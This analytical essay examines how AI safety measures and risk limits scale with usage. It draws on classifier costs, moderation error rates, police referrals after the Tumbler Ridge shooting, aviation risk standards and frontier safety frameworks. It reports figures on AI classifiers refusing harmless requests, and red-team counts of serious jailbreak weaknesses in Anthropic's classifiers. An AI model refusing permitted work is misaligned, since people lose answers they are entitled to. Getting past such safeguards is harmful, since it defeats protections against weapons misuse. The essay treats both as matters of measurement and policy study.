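The best public data on the burden of such checks come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are designed to stop people from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the original system increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. Because that increase amounts to only 19 conversations, the true figure could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 points. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, an increase of 0.38 points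 would mean 380,000 extra refusals.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs much less computing. It begins with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity while the model writes its answer. In one example, a probe needs about 20,000 times less computing per token than a small separate classifier. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues compared this design with three others.

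| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious weaknesses that paid testers found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
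| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

Simple arithmetic explains most of the last saving. In the third design, the small classifier costs a third as much as the larger one and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the average cost per exchange is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of running the larger classifier on everything. The probe costs almost nothing and passes on 5.5%, which reduces the figure to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43. If the earlier design still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the new one would add less than 1%.

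The evidence that the new system refuses fewer harmless questions is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.05% for the new system and 0.073% for the earlier design, a reduction of about a third. Two of the other designs refused even less. They also contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, a nearly eightfold improvement, but that comparison is not like-for-like. People seeking help with such weapons are rare enough that most of these refusals probably affected harmless questions. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a 0.05% rate would mean 1.25 million refusals a day.

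It is also uncertain how much harder the new system is to break. If it were as weak as the earlier design, testers would have found about four serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have had a 12% chance of finding one or none.

The system's cost rises in proportion to traffic, because the Haiku classifier examines about one exchange in 18 regardless of the service's size. The system also covers only one family of dangers. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company can run several classifiers at once, each detecting a particular kind of harm. If 20 classifiers each blocked a different 0.05% of traffic, users would lose 1% of their answers.

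### Error rates in EU reports

The Digital Services Act requires companies to publish error rates for automated moderation. According to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), they must give the accuracy, precision and recall of their systems for content removed automatically, and the largest services must break down their accuracy figures by language. (Recall is the share of violations that a system catches.)

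Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is the least useful of the three when violations are rare. The classifier in the base-rate example is 99.9% accurate, although 99% of its flags are wrong. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate.

TikTok (2025) reported that it removed around 27.8 million pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and that its moderation was 99.2% accurate. If this means that 0.8% of removals were mistakes, TikTok wrongly removed about 222,000 pieces, or 1,200 a day. If the figure also counts content that TikTok correctly left up, the number of wrongful removals could be much higher. TikTok presented the figure as an improvement on the previous half-year's 99.12%, which means the error rate fell by about a tenth. A rise of about 10% in the number of decisions would bring the number of mistakes back to its earlier level.

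Recall is harder to measure than precision, because a company also has to sample the content it left up.

OpenAI's report for 2024 gives no error rate for its automated moderation, only a 42% improvement in a new moderation model's score on an internal test that combines precision and recall. This doesn't show how accurate the model is, because the score could have risen from 0.30 to 0.43 or from 0.65 to 0.92, out of a maximum of 1. The language results are more informative. The new version did better in Spanish, German, Chinese, Indonesian and several other languages than the old one did in English, which matters for a service whose users increasingly write in other languages.

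OpenAI's later figures count warnings as suspensions of service, and count each action separately when the company takes several over one piece of content, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. A rise in suspensions could therefore mean only that OpenAI sent more warnings.

### Moderators per million users

The EU reports also count moderators. The first ones, from late 2023, allow a rough comparison between three social networks.

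| Service | Moderators | Monthly EU users | Moderators per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2,294 | about 110 million | about 21 |
| TikTok | 6,125 | about 135 million | about 45 |
| YouTube | 16,974 | about 400 million | about 42 |

YouTube had three times as many users as TikTok and nearly three times as many moderators, so it had almost as many moderators per user despite its larger size. X was the smallest of the three but had half as many moderators per user as the others. The owner's choices seem to affect staffing more than the number of users does, though three services are too few to fit a scaling exponent. The counts also aren't fully comparable, because X's included people who reviewed posts from outside the EU.

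The user numbers that platforms report are also doubtful. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. If a company counts people more than once, it has more moderators per person than its report implies.

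At the other end of the scale, the Irish mobile phone brand 48 reported two moderators and nine moderation measures for its community forum. A forum needs somebody to check posts even if almost nobody misbehaves, so very small services have high staffing costs per user.

Each language also requires a minimum number of moderators. In 2023 X listed 81 moderators who worked in German, 52 in French and one in Dutch. One moderator cannot cover nights and holidays, even if few Dutch posts need review. A service that expands into 20 new languages must either hire people for each one or rely on software whose mistakes its staff can't spot because they don't read the language.

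The work of keeping records also grows with enforcement. The eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied sent the EU's public database 630 million explanations of moderation decisions in six months, or about 3.4 million a day. Some platforms fell behind, and half of X's explanations arrived more than a month after the decision. LinkedIn and Snapchat usually sent theirs the same day.

Rapid growth doesn't always overwhelm moderators. In 2017 Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues studied ten Reddit communities that received a surge of newcomers when the site began showing those communities to all users by default. Votes for posts and comments dipped, then recovered to their old level or higher, and complaints about low-quality content did not become more common. Strong moderation helped, but Reddit had picked communities that were already successful, so less healthy ones might have coped worse.

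Reddit's moderators also get free help from other users, who vote down bad posts and report abuse. A private conversation with a chatbot has no other readers, so the company must find violations itself or rely on the user to report them. In September 2025, researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin sent OpenAI 20 such reports, and the company answered one, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. A test from one account can't establish the usual response rate, but it shows that OpenAI's reporting system could fail repeatedly.

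### Where economies of scale run out

If a company has fixed safety costs *F* and spends *k* on each user, its total cost is *F* + *kN* for *N* users. The next table uses invented values of $20 million a year for *F* and 10 cents a year for *k*.

| Users | Annual cost | Cost per user | Scaling exponent since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $20.1 million | $20.10 | – |
| 10 million | $21 million | $2.10 | 0.02 |
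| 100 million | $30 million | $0.30 | 0.15 |
| 1 billion | $120 million | $0.12 | 0.60 |

At first, growth adds little cost, because the company has already paid for its classifiers, rules and experts. By the last row, most of the spending rises with use, and further growth can never bring the cost per user below 10 cents. A service with a billion users can therefore save much more only by making each check cheaper, as Anthropic did with the probe.

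Small companies may therefore go without good safeguards, since few can afford $20 a user. They can avoid part of the fixed cost if a larger company shares its work. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI released a child abuse detection tool along with practical resources for other developers.

### Tumbler Ridge and the decision to alert police

Companies can automate police referrals less than any other moderation step, because a wrong decision either way can ruin or end a life. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Its automated systems had flagged conversations describing gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic.

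The detection systems had therefore worked, and people had looked at the case. OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O’Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had considered telling the police but did not find "credible and imminent planning". Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* summarises Wall Street Journal reporting that roughly a dozen employees saw the account and some wanted to contact the police. Edelson is a law firm that represents plaintiffs and is not a neutral source.

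The word "imminent" was part of the problem. The attack came nearly eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who had foreseen it might not have called it imminent. The ban also didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT, and OpenAI discovered a second account only after the attacker's name became public.

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had adopted its current, more flexible criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts were helping with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under these criteria. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

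Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that Sam Altman later apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California over the failure, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company is also fighting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents. Nobody knows whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack.

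A lower threshold for referring users to the police catches more future attackers, but it also leads to more reports of people who would never have hurt anyone. Suppose investigators examine 20,000 violent conversations from different users in three months, and 20 of those users will go on to attack somebody. Under a strict rule, investigators refer 200 users, including five of the attackers. Under a looser rule, they refer 2,000, including 12. The looser rule gives police a chance to stop seven more attacks, but 1,793 more harmless people are reported, or about 256 for each additional attacker. If the user base grows tenfold, that ratio stays the same, but the numbers of missed attackers and needless police visits also grow tenfold.

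OpenAI's actual referrals numbered more than 200 between July and September 2026, about one for every six million weekly users. Two cases from this year show what can follow a referral. In Florida, a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. He was also harassing her directly. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which relays a USA Today report. In Brazil, police held a farmer for 54 days on suspicion of planning to kill his son and attack police officers. Rijo notes that the farmer's lawyer denies his guilt.

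Anthropic faces the same choice with less public guidance. Brinsa, a consultant, writes in the blog post *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) that the company reported two Claude conversations to police within six weeks and has published no threshold for doing so.

Companies could also make each referral more informative by including the chatbot's replies. A Florida officer said the file contained only the man's messages, and the Brazilian farmer's lawyer makes the same complaint. Without the replies, police can't tell whether a user raised a violent idea unprompted or was answering the chatbot's questions about a story. Including them would cost OpenAI almost nothing at a few hundred referrals a quarter, though it would give police more of a user's private conversation.

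## Limits per query and limits on total harm

Anyone who sets a safety limit for an AI model has to choose whether to limit the rate of harm or the total.

A per-query limit caps the probability of harm in a single use, for example at one severe failure per million messages. An aggregate limit caps the expected harm from all use over a period, for example at ten severe failures a year, or the probability of a disaster in that period.

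### Converting one limit into the other

If every message carries the same risk, the conversion is a division:

per-query limit = aggregate limit ÷ number of queries in the period

Suppose a company sets a limit of 10 severe harms a year and its model handles a trillion messages a year, slightly more than ChatGPT's annual traffic at the mid-2025 rate. The limit allows one severe harm per 100 billion messages. If use triples, the company must cut that rate to a third, or the expected number of harms will rise to 30 a year.

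| Messages a year | Rate that keeps the total at 10 harms | Expected harms at a fixed rate of 1 in 100 billion | Clean tests needed to confirm the rate in the second column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 300 million |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 100 billion | 10 | 300 billion |
| 3 trillion | 1 in 300 billion | 30 | 900 billion |
| 10 trillion | 1 in 1 trillion | 100 | 3 trillion |

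The last column comes from the rule of three. With a budget of 10 harms, the number of tests is always 30% of a year's traffic, so a service that grows tenfold needs ten times as many tests.

The table assumes that growth doesn't change the harm rate. If total harm grew as use to the power of 1.2, tripling use would lead to about 37 harms instead of 30. The company would have to cut its failure rate by 73% to stay within budget, instead of 67%.

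If the aggregate limit is a 1% chance of disaster in a year, and a trillion messages each carry the same independent risk, the limit per message is about one in 100 trillion. This conversion doesn't work for messages that share a cause of failure. The chance of disaster then depends much more on how often that cause arises than on how many messages people send.

### Showing that a rate is low enough

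No company can run 300 billion tests on each new model, so companies need other evidence. Forecasts from small samples can help. Angell and colleagues found that their estimates for a set of queries could approximate the risk on queries they hadn't tested. But nobody has checked such forecasts at a scale close to a trillion messages.

A company can also test its safeguards separately. Suppose a model writes a dangerous answer once in 100,000 messages, a classifier misses one in 1,000 of those answers, and a second check misses one in 1,000 of the answers that get past the classifier. Multiplying the three rates gives one harm per 100 billion messages. Confirming each rate separately would take about 300,000 messages and 6,000 dangerous answers, far fewer than the 300 billion tests needed to confirm the combined rate directly.

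If the second check misses everything that the classifier misses, the true rate is one in 100 million, and a trillion messages would bring 10,000 severe harms instead of 10. The company therefore has to test the second check on answers that the classifier missed, which are hard to collect.

Benchmark scores need their own conversion before they can be compared with either kind of limit, because dangerous requests make up a far larger share of benchmarks than of real traffic. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) estimates a platform's expected annual copyright liability from its number of queries, the share that are relevant attempts to bypass safeguards, the chance that the model fails, and the likely financial penalty. If a model fails on 5% of a benchmark's prompts and one real message in 10,000 resembles those prompts, the model fails on five of every million real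 messages.

### One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours

Aviation regulators have used very low limits for decades. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that the agency began assigning probabilities to system failures in 1982. Aircraft were gaining more safety-critical systems, and the FAA wanted to keep the chance of a catastrophic accident from rising with them.

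According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the best-known limit came from a target of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million flight hours. A typical large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so dividing the target equally gave each condition a limit of one failure per billion flight hours. An aircraft with 500 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, would have one accident per 2 million hours and miss the target.

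An AI company could divide a harm budget in the same way. With 20 kinds of severe failure and a budget of 10 harms a year, an equal split would allow half a harm a year for each kind, or one harm per 2 trillion messages.

Aviation's overall target is a rate, so it permits twice as many accidents if airlines fly twice as many hours. But the people who set the limit also considered total risk. According to MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability*, the original aim was for each failure type to have less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in 10 million flight hours. European guidance reproduced by Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, describes catastrophic failures as so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operating life of all aircraft of one type.

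That description fits the hourly limit only if the fleet isn't too large. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 432 million hours in total, and a failure at the hourly limit would occur 0.43 times on average. In a fleet ten times as large, with the same risk per hour, it would occur about four times.

Besides setting numerical limits, the FAA tells aircraft designers to assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to ensure that such a failure isn't catastrophic. It also treats multiple failures as one unless the designer can show that they are independent. By that standard, an AI company couldn't count two classifiers as separate protections until it had shown that they fail independently.

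### Risk to a passenger and risk to a fleet

Once aircraft are in service, the FAA checks newly discovered faults against both kinds of limit. The agency's draft *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* describes the method. The FAA released the draft for comment in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025).

Individual risk is the chance that a fault kills a given person on board in one flight hour, and the guideline is one in 10 million. Fleet risk covers all affected aircraft for the rest of their operating lives. The guideline is three expected deaths for aircraft carrying 150 people or more. For aircraft carrying fewer, it is 0.02 "weighted events", meaning the number of accidents multiplied by the share of people on board they would kill.

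The handbook gives a hypothetical example in which an entertainment control unit has short-circuited nine times in 8.64 million flight hours. An engineer estimates that one short circuit in 200 would lead to a crash, and that a crash would kill 68% of those on board. The fleet will average 335 aircraft over the next 33 years and fly about 8.5 million more hours.

| Measure | Result | Guideline |
|---|---|---|
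| Individual risk, per flight hour | 3.5 in a billion | 100 in a billion |
| Fleet risk, over the remaining life of the fleet | 0.03 weighted events | 0.02 weighted events |

Each passenger's risk is less than a twentieth of the guideline for individual risk, but the fleet's risk is one and a half times its guideline, so the fault appears to be a safety issue. If the fleet had about 220 aircraft instead of 335, the same fault would be within both guidelines.

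### The Boeing 737 MAX estimate

In October 2018, a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor caused its flight-control software to push the nose down. In a risk assessment completed on December 3, the FAA projected 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix the software, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The projected number of crashes was 770 times the fleet guideline of 0.02.

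The House Transportation Committee's *Final Boeing 737 MAX Report* describes a prediction of more than 15 fatal crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years, while Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the period as a lifetime of about 45 years. Depending on the period, the average is one crash every two or three years.

The FAA had already issued emergency instructions to pilots. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared a fix, which the agency expected by July 2019. That March, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing everyone on board.

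A fleet's expected harm over its lifetime can be large even when the risk in the next few months is small. If 15.4 crashes are spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, there is one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years. At that rate, the 387 aircraft delivered by March 2019 would have had less than a 3% chance of a crash in eight months. A limit on lifetime harm is therefore not enough to decide whether to ground a fleet today.

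The draft handbook has a separate guideline for the period before a repair. For large aircraft, the guideline is three expected deaths, or one if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident. By the same rough arithmetic, the 737 MAX would have had three to five expected deaths before the planned fix, which is over both figures.

The estimate also depended on a guess that one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. The House committee considered this far too optimistic, since one of Boeing's test pilots had responded too slowly in a simulator. At one in ten, the same method would have projected 154 crashes. A National Academies of Sciences panel later recommended that the FAA account for such uncertainty and have outsiders review its most important assessments. The panel found that the agency had only one recognised expert in the method.

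### UK limits for individuals and for large accidents

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) separates the risk to one person from the risk of an accident that kills many. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports the same division in many industries and countries. Regulators largely agree on the limit for one person, and many, including the HSE, use a yearly risk of death of one in a million.

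Safety limits differ much more for large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million, under a UK limit for transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. Part of the gap may come from how much activity each limit covers, because a limit for one tunnel should be stricter than a limit for all of a country's tunnels.

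Neither a limit on each person's risk nor a limit on large accidents caps the total number of separate deaths. If a chatbot exposed each of 1.2 billion users to a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death, about 1,200 people would die every year. Each user's risk would be within the individual limit, and no single event would kill enough people to breach the limit on large accidents.

British law sets no limit on total deaths, but another of its principles requires more of a company as its user base grows. If a risk is neither unacceptable nor low enough to need no further action, the company must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". It may stop when the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a safeguard costs a fixed $10 million a year and prevents one death a year per 100 million users. For a service with a million users, that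 is $1 billion per life saved, and the company could reasonably decline. For a service with a billion users, it is $1 million per life saved, and refusing would be hard to justify.

### The case for per-query limits

A per-query limit allows comparison between companies of different sizes. Suppose a large service handles a billion messages a day and causes one severe harm per 100 million, or 10 a day. A small one handles 10 million messages a day and causes one severe harm per 10 million, or one a day. Under an aggregate limit of five severe harms a day per company, the large service would have to improve or turn users away, while the small one could continue unchanged, even though its answers are ten times as likely to cause severe harm. If all the large service's users moved to the small one and its failure rate stayed the same, total harm would rise from 11 a day to 101.

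Benefits also tend to grow with use. If a million people get useful medical advice from a chatbot and a few get bad advice, a thousandfold increase in both leaves the ratio unchanged. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators took a ratio of risk to benefit from aviation, with benefit measured by company revenue, and applied it to shipping. Revenue is a poor measure of AI's benefits because much of the value of a scientific discovery, for example, never reaches the company that built the model.

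The weakness of a fixed per-query limit is that it permits unlimited total harm, because a service can keep growing without ever breaking it.

Companies can also meet a per-query limit by adding harmless queries. If a service with a billion messages a day launches an autocomplete feature that makes 9 billion more model calls a day, its average harm rate falls by 90% without making anyone safer. Separate limits for each product would prevent this, as would limits for the riskiest kinds of use. Similarly, when some flights are more dangerous than others, the FAA calculates individual risk for those flights instead of averaging over all of them.

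### The case for aggregate limits

The workload of hospitals, police and courts depends on the total number of people harmed, which can be high even when the rate of harm per message is low, if the number of messages is enormous. Individually small harms can also add up to a large social change. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) initially considered only malicious uses of dangerous capabilities. After consulting other experts, they broadened their definition of intolerable risk to include cumulative effects such as large-scale discrimination by many AI systems.

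The argument is stronger for disasters. A company can predict the yearly cost of frequent small frauds and compensate the victims. A 1% yearly chance of killing a million people averages 10,000 deaths a year, but no year will look like that average. Society can't offset one such disaster against 99 quiet years. The same risk spread over a trillion messages is one in 100 trillion per message, which sounds negligible.

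However, companies can evade a limit on total harm by dividing use among several companies or models. If each company is allowed to cause 10 severe harms a year, ten companies are allowed to cause 100. If the limit applied to each model instead, one company could get the same result by splitting its traffic among ten models.

Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit on how much each company increases risk needs a baseline, which might include the AI systems competitors are expected to release. Every company could then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

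A shared budget would solve the problem of dividing up use. Suppose the industry handles 5 trillion messages a year and a regulator allows it 10 severe harms in total. Sharing the budget in proportion to use gives every company the same limit of one harm per 500 billion messages, so a company gains nothing by splitting in two. If the industry's traffic doubles, the regulator halves the rate for everyone. A small company would then have to become safer because its competitors had grown, which may seem unfair, but its users would be at least as well protected as anyone else's.

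This scheme needs reliable counts of messages and harms from every company. Those don't exist today, and nobody can count queries to open-weight models.

### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI asked whether companies should set explicit limits on the risk from their most advanced models. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In one of their examples, an AI system may add no more than a set number of percentage points to the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. This limit is aggregate because it covers all use of the system. They distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do, such as give usable instructions for a biological weapon.

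In their view, risk thresholds have several advantages. They concern harm to society directly, while a capability may turn out to be harmless. They let a company compare dangers as different as cyberattacks and biological weapons and spend its safety budget where it reduces the most risk. Setting a threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable once it has seen the estimate. And because a threshold doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, companies can invent better ones.

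Koessler and colleagues also answer four objections:

- The most serious is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and companies know about their models while governments hold the intelligence about attackers. Koessler and colleagues accept this, and conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them.
- A general-purpose technology has countless effects that its maker can't foresee. They reply that regulators can specify which effects count, for example by including harm to users but leaving out job losses.
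- Companies will be tempted to produce low estimates. Regulators could check the estimates, or require outside assessors who each judge only one step towards a disaster and so can't easily steer the final result.
- People disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Companies already make that choice every time they release a model, so avoiding an explicit threshold only hides it.

The last reply is persuasive, but the reply about low estimates is less so. A regulator made the 737 MAX assessment using an established method, and the result still depended on a guess about pilots. Dividing the forecast into steps wouldn't have helped if nobody could estimate the step involving pilots.

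Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push risk above that level without extra safeguards, and rely mainly on those capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Schuett, Williams and colleagues, in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, gave the same advice to the US standards agency NIST, whose draft guidance had recommended comparing risk estimates directly with a threshold before release.

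This approach can fail to account for scale. A model has the same capabilities whether a thousand people use it or a billion. The number of users affects the decision only if the company included it when calculating the capability threshold, and the threshold becomes outdated if use later grows far beyond what the company assumed. The period a limit covers also affects which harms it includes. Koessler and colleagues suggest 12 months, which fits a business cycle, but note that developing a biological weapon may take several years and would then fall outside the limit.

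### Attempts to put numbers on the thresholds

Companies have made little progress on stating how much risk they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance because the company referred to "severe harm" without defining it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers still commonly use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk and measure added risk from different baselines.

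Raman and colleagues argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety to allow for uncertain estimates. In the trillion-message example, a company that thinks its estimate could be wrong by a factor of 10 could aim for one expected harm a year instead of 10.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to express different companies' thresholds in a common unit. For cyberattacks, they estimate yearly damage with a breakdown like that of Murray and colleagues, subtract the damage that would occur without AI, and adjust for how the company releases the model. They estimate that keeping the added damage from a model like Claude Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year would require cutting its effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion of damage a year.

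They present these figures as illustrations because many of the inputs are their own guesses. The result scales with their estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage, $500 billion a year, which could be as low as $100 billion. At that lower estimate, public access would still add about $13 billion. The $1 billion benchmark comes from US state laws, where it applies to a single incident, so it is only loosely comparable to an annual total.

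In the end, Anterola and colleagues based their proposed trigger on capability as well. Extra safeguards would begin when a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the first models did in April 2026. They say this trigger would still apply even if the dollar estimates changed. They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) addresses the problem that use and conditions change after release. It defines risk as expected harm over a set period and proposes software that continually updates its estimate of that risk and restricts a system to keep the risk within a "risk budget". The software can't observe the total risk directly, so it infers it from the system's behaviour, and the mathematical guarantees hold only under stated assumptions. A company would still need independent evidence that the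 estimates were right.

### Matching the limit to the harm

A per-query limit works well for frequent, small harms, such as wrong answers about a tax form, because the failures are common enough to measure and companies can be compared fairly. For mental health crises, a per-user limit makes more sense. In both cases the regulator should also track total harm and tighten the limit as use grows, or require every safeguard whose cost is reasonable for the number of people it protects.

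When failures are correlated, there should be a limit on how much harm one event can do. A per-query limit and a cap on the yearly total both allow the same number of failures whether they arrive steadily or in bursts. A limit on the chance of more than 5,000 failures in a day could restrict bursts, but that chance is hard to estimate. A company could instead use staged rollouts, which cap the number of people a new fault can reach at first.

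For catastrophic misuse, a per-query limit is nearly useless. If a group needs 1,000 answers to build a weapon and the service handles a trillion messages a year, the harmful share is one in a billion. If ordinary traffic triples, that share falls by two-thirds while the danger stays the same. A more useful limit would cap the yearly probability of a disaster from all companies' models combined. Nobody can yet measure that probability well, so capability thresholds with a wide safety margin are the most practical way to enforce the cap. The thresholds should apply to small services too, because an attacker needs access to only one sufficiently capable model, however few other people use it.

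## User numbers in company policies and in law

Before releasing a model, a company could estimate how many people will use it and how much total harm to expect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish rules and risk assessments for their models, but expected user numbers play almost no part in them. The EU bases some legal duties on a service's number of users, and China's internet regulator has proposed doing the same. California and New York instead base duties on the computing power used to train a model and on the developer's revenue.

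### Usage policies and system cards

All three companies' usage policies forbid building weapons of mass destruction, attacking computer networks or sexualising children, and a single request can break these rules. Rules against spam depend on quantity, but only on how much one customer sends.

It is fair to judge individuals without regard to the number of users, since a fraud costs the victim the same whether the chatbot has a thousand users or a billion. But a company can enforce its policy equally well every year while total misuse rises a hundredfold because its user base has grown.

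System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, mostly describe how a model responds to test prompts. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 covers prompts about forbidden uses, users' wellbeing and bias. Compared with earlier models, the two did about as well overall and rarely refused harmless requests, but some of their responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm were worse.

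Suppose the share of suicidal users who get a poor response rises from 2% to 3%. The number of additional people affected depends on how many such users the service has. If 1.8 million users a week show signs of suicidal intent, as OpenAI's 2025 estimate would imply for ChatGPT today, 18,000 more people a week get a poor response. On a service a thousandth of the size, the increase is 18 people a week, though the company could publish the same system card in both cases.

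Calculating such totals requires a failure rate from real use. System cards rarely give one, because test sets contain a much higher share of difficult prompts than ordinary traffic does. Google's November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro gives its automated safety results as changes from the previous model, so a reader can't tell how often either model fails. OpenAI's replays of past conversations are more useful because they estimate failures per 100,000 real replies, and anyone who knew the number of replies could calculate the total.

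### Capability thresholds in safety frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks are AI companies' policies for preventing catastrophes. They set out which dangers a company looks for and when a model needs stronger safeguards.

| Framework | Main dangers | What calls for stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | A dangerous ability, or heavy reliance on AI in sensitive work |
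| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | A "High" or "Critical" level of ability |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 version | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | A "critical capability level" |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers only harms that would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Harm that builds up gradually across millions of users would usually fall outside the framework, and OpenAI deals with it under other policies.

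Google's threshold for harmful manipulation comes closest to an aggregate limit. A model reaches the threshold if it could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and so add expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends on how many people talk to the model, but Google doesn't put a number on "severe" and still defines the threshold by what a model can do.

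Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists "capability or usage" thresholds, where usage means how much an organisation relies on a model and what the model can access, rather than how many users it has. One threshold concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that can reach sensitive assets, so that they could commit sabotage with lasting consequences. An AI company with a few hundred employees could cross that threshold even though a chatbot with a billion casual users might not.

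Anthropic's recommended standard for chemical and biological weapons is set per attacker. If a model could help people with basic technical training make these weapons, its developer should show that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Many people wouldn't call it significant if a model raised each would-be attacker's yearly chance of success by one in 100,000. But the added chance of a catastrophe would be about 0.1% a year with 100 such attackers and nearly 10% with 10,000.

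Growth in use also does not oblige Anthropic to reassess a model early. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months. It promises an extra analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model, or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. If use of an existing model grew tenfold in two months, Anthropic would not have to consider that growth before its next regular report.

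US government guidance puts more emphasis on numbers of people. In the January 2025 draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the standards agency NIST asks developers to consider how many malicious actors may exist, and whether a model would let them act more often or on a larger scale. But the guidance is voluntary, and NIST lets each developer decide how those numbers should affect a release.

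### How much use counts in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's two risk reports from this year contain the clearest public examples of a company considering how much its models are used. *Risk Report* (2026), from February, assesses all the company's models together, including those only its own staff could use, which is the right scope for an aggregate limit.

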